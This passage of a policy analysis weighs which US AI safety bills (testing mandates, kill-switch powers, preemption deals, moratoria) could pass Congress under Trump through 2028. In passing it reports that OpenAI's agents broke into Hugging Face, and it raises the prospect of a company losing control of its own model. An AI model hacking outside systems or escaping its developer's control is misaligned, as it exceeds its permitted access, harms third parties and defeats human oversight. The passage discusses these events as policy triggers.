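| Data center moratorium | S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 | Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Yes | Very low |
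| Pause and superintelligence ban | Sanders–Casar proposal | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Yes | Close to zero |

**Investigations.** Democratic chairs can issue subpoenas from January without the consent of Trump or any Republican. They could demand the unpublished review framework, the evidence behind the June ban, or a developer's internal incident reports. Senator Ed Markey joked that there would be a great many subpoenas, according to Newsroom America. Basu reports that Senator Gallego of Arizona wants a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power. The Senate can create one by resolution, although Republicans could filibuster it. Subpoenas produce the kind of evidence that a later bill would need, but they don't limit any model themselves.

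The Senate can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees. Burgat calls this "the number one thing" that Democrats control alone. For example, they could refuse to confirm a new commerce secretary until CAISI's test results are published. Trump could respond by leaving an acting official in the job.

**Reports and audits.** The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the lighter bills. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan took it from their June draft, the Great American AI Act. Its duties grow with the size of the developer. Trump has also moved furthest on this subject, since the Accord he signed in September includes outside audits. Trahan, who has an obvious interest in the bill's success, argues that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver. But she now wants to override fewer state laws than the July text would, and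 each state law she protects makes the bill less attractive to Republicans.

**Compulsory testing.** The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department run a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have to take part before releasing such a model or be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill as introduced sets no pass mark, so a developer could fail the tests and still release the model. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include licensing or nationalization.

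Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. They did not get a date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none of the three proposals from Hawley, Kennedy and Sanders had a timetable. Hawley's sponsorship helps with Republican votes, but the plan for permanent oversight hurts, because Trump's advisers had complained that Biden's AI order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

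**Liability.** Democrats are preparing bills on company liability, independent testing and consumer protection, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. Hashim thinks strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless, may now be possible. But the White House asked Congress in March to shield developers from some liability. State legislatures can expand liability without Trump's approval, so a federal fight is less urgent for supporters.

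**Emergency shutdown.** On July 23, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, followed with his own version in September. A shutdown power might appeal to Trump more than a licensing requirement would, because it leaves companies alone until an official acts and fits his claim that a strong president is the only guardrail the country needs. Democrats may hesitate to give that discretion to a president whose defense secretary blacklisted Anthropic. The power would also be of little use if officials learned about an attack only after it was over, so it would work best alongside a law that makes companies report incidents quickly.

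Of the efforts involving Republicans, the September Senate talks came closest to a strict limit. John Thune, then the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were pursuing a narrow plan to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. On September 11, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a draft that would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role. Three days later, the negotiators were discussing a bigger role for the commerce secretary (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the package as a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws.

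Whether such a power amounts to licensing depends on what happens if officials do nothing. A license keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, while a power to block lets the developer go ahead unless officials object in time. An understaffed agency would therefore delay everyone under licensing but let everything through under a blocking power. A judge would decide more slowly than the commerce secretary and be harder for the president to influence. Trump might accept a blocking power because his own appointee would hold it, but the companies and many Democrats would worry about it for the same reason.

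The talks stalled before the election. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators disagreed over how far to go, though the bill was still the most likely route to action that year. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that by September 29 it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. Democrats need only four Republicans to restart the talks, and Thune's involvement suggests that four might support a narrow plan. Nothing public shows that he would support letting officials block releases.

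**Moratorium, caps and bans.** Hashim lists a data center moratorium among the newly possible ideas, but a national one would block the construction that Trump most wants to protect, and its supporters disagree about what should end it. A compute cap would threaten much of the same investment and has less public support. Sanders and Casar want to go further by banning superintelligence, pausing the development of advanced AI, and threatening violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to Basu, who found Democrats split on whether to shut AI development down. Such a bill might not get the 218 votes needed to pass the full House, let alone the 290 needed to override a veto. Trump would have to negotiate an international limit himself.

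### What Trump might accept in exchange

A bill that Trump dislikes could still pass if it came with something he wants. Democrats can offer their votes, which he needs to get any ordinary bill through the Senate for the rest of his term.

One possible deal is **federal preemption of state AI laws in exchange for federal safety duties**. Trump has tried to override state AI laws since 2025, but only Congress can do it reliably, so support for preemption is the most valuable thing Democrats could trade. But California already requires safety plans and incident reports, and New York will from January 2027. If a federal law imposed the same duties and fully preempted state law, Democrats would gain nothing new in those states and have less freedom to go further.

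The 269-page June draft of the Great American AI Act combined audits of the biggest developers every six months with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If six Democratic senators refused to vote for preemption, a bill would need ten Republicans instead of four. Trahan's proposal to override only the weaker state laws would win back some of those Democrats, but companies would still have to follow California's rules wherever they were tougher, so Trump would get much less.

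Delay helps Democrats in this negotiation because the companies can expect worse terms if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. That gives the companies a reason to push Trump toward a deal in 2027 and Democrats a reason to wait.

**Permitting reform.** Trump's 2025 order on data centers could speed up permits only as far as existing statutes allow. He needs Congress to pass a law that shortens environmental reviews or limits lawsuits against projects. He might well sign a bill that combined faster permits with mandatory audits, because it would give him growth in return for a rule that hardly slows investment. Democrats would be harder to persuade, since many of them have just won elections by opposing data centers. Faster building would also strengthen the opposition to a compute cap.

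AI limits could become law as clauses in bills that have to pass. The government needs annual spending bills to stay open, and Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year. A president who vetoes one of these over an AI clause takes the blame for blocking everything else in it. Congress overrode Trump only once in his first term, on a defense bill he had vetoed partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits. The House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13.

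Leaders of both parties protect these bills for the same reason, and they usually drop any clause that threatens passage, as they did with preemption in 2025. Spending bills are also better suited to controlling agencies than to controlling companies. Congress could double CAISI's budget or bar the Justice Department from spending money on suing states over AI laws, but neither step would make a developer delay a model.

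**Child safety.** Trump will sign AI laws that protect children or victims of sexual abuse. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The House passed it 409 to 2.

Fiefia's Utah bill covered both public safety plans and child protection plans, and the White House still called it unfixable. The administration seems able to tell frontier model rules apart from child safety rules. A child safety bill could get modest transparency rules for frontier models past Trump if those rules applied to the companies the bill already covered, but a licensing clause would be easy to spot and remove.

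### Asking for a little or a lot

Supporters of AI safety rules disagree about which of these bills to push. One camp wants to back whatever can pass by 2028. The other thinks that a modest law would use up the attention needed to pass a serious one, and that loudly demanding strict limits makes them more achievable. When the June draft came out, Roll Call quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

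The history of health policy gives some evidence that modest bills are more likely to pass. Stevenson recalls that Bill Clinton's ambitious health plan never reached a final vote even though his party controlled Congress, while a narrower bipartisan health insurance bill later became law. In California, similarly, the AI bill SB 1047 was vetoed, and the lighter SB 53 later became law. Casey Newton's warning, as summarized by Newsroom America, also supports this view. After 2016, Congress debated social media for years without passing meaningful regulation, and left the matter to judges and juries.

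The case against modest bills is that Congress seldom returns to a subject after passing a law on it. It passed a weak law on toxic chemicals in 1976 and did not overhaul it until 2016. In the meantime, regulators struggled to restrict even asbestos. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, many members would consider AI dealt with, and opponents of a stricter bill could argue for waiting to see how the new law worked.

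The history of American drug law partly supports each side. In 1906 Congress banned false labels, which is roughly a transparency rule. In 1938 it required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and in 1962 that the drug worked. The 1906 law did not prevent the later, stricter ones, and it built up an agency that could enforce them. But the process took 56 years, and Congress passed the 1938 and 1962 laws only after drug disasters.

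The claim that bold demands shift the debate is harder to test. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with about 2,800 Americans. Participants read about a movement with a moderate faction and, in some versions, a radical one. The radical faction increased support for the moderates when it used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, but a radical agenda alone did not. If that result carries over to Congress, the Sanders–Casar bill will not by itself make licensing look reasonable. But legislators may behave differently from survey participants, for example by using a colleague's extreme bill as political cover for supporting a milder one.

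Events in 2026 fit the experiment fairly well. By September, senators were discussing a power to block models, which would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. Those discussions followed the Hugging Face attack and warnings from inside the industry, including the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. Campaigners had been asking for a pause since 2023 with much less effect.

Much of this dispute depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027, there won't be time for a second, stricter law, and a transparency rule passed that summer would mostly document what went wrong. If dangerous systems are ten years away, an early law that provides for training inspectors and collecting incident reports is worthwhile. People who are unsure can ask for a modest law that leaves room for a stricter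 one by letting states go further and by expiring on a fixed date, so that Congress has to vote again. The three-year freeze in the June draft had an expiration date but did not let states go further.

### How an accident or a market crash could change the odds

In the fall of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. A stronger drug bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and it became law the following June. The deaths led Congress to pass it, but the text was ready because people had worked on it for four years when it seemed unlikely to pass. This is a good reason to draft an AI licensing bill in 2027 even if Trump is sure to veto it.

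The Hugging Face attack was a milder test, since it killed nobody and did little economic damage. It prompted a House bill within days and helped start a burst of activity in September, when some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Congress went into recess without passing them. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that before the election Congress could plausibly pass only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

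A deadly accident would do more to bring about strict limits, though perhaps not at first in Congress. The June ban took hours and needed no votes, so Trump would probably act by letter again and then argue that no law was necessary. Members of Congress would find it hard to defend voluntary audits if an American company lost control of its own model, but if the model were Chinese, they would be more likely to tighten chip exports and tell American developers to hurry.

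A market crash could make limits on AI more or less likely. Rozen reported that AI stocks fell worldwide on September 14 after industry leaders called for a slowdown, although Trump had dismissed their warnings the day before. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to Smith. Trump is unlikely to sign a limit while investors are selling, because he would get the blame for whatever happened next.

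After a crash, the economic growth argument against limits would be weaker, but the public might also worry less about AI if the companies building it were going bankrupt, and Congress would be busy with unemployment. Congress would have its best chance to impose limits if the industry asked for help. In 2008, it attached limits on executive pay to its rescue of the banks. If it made inspections a condition of federal loans, a developer that needed a loan to finish a data center could hardly refuse, and Trump would have to choose between accepting the condition and letting the company fail.
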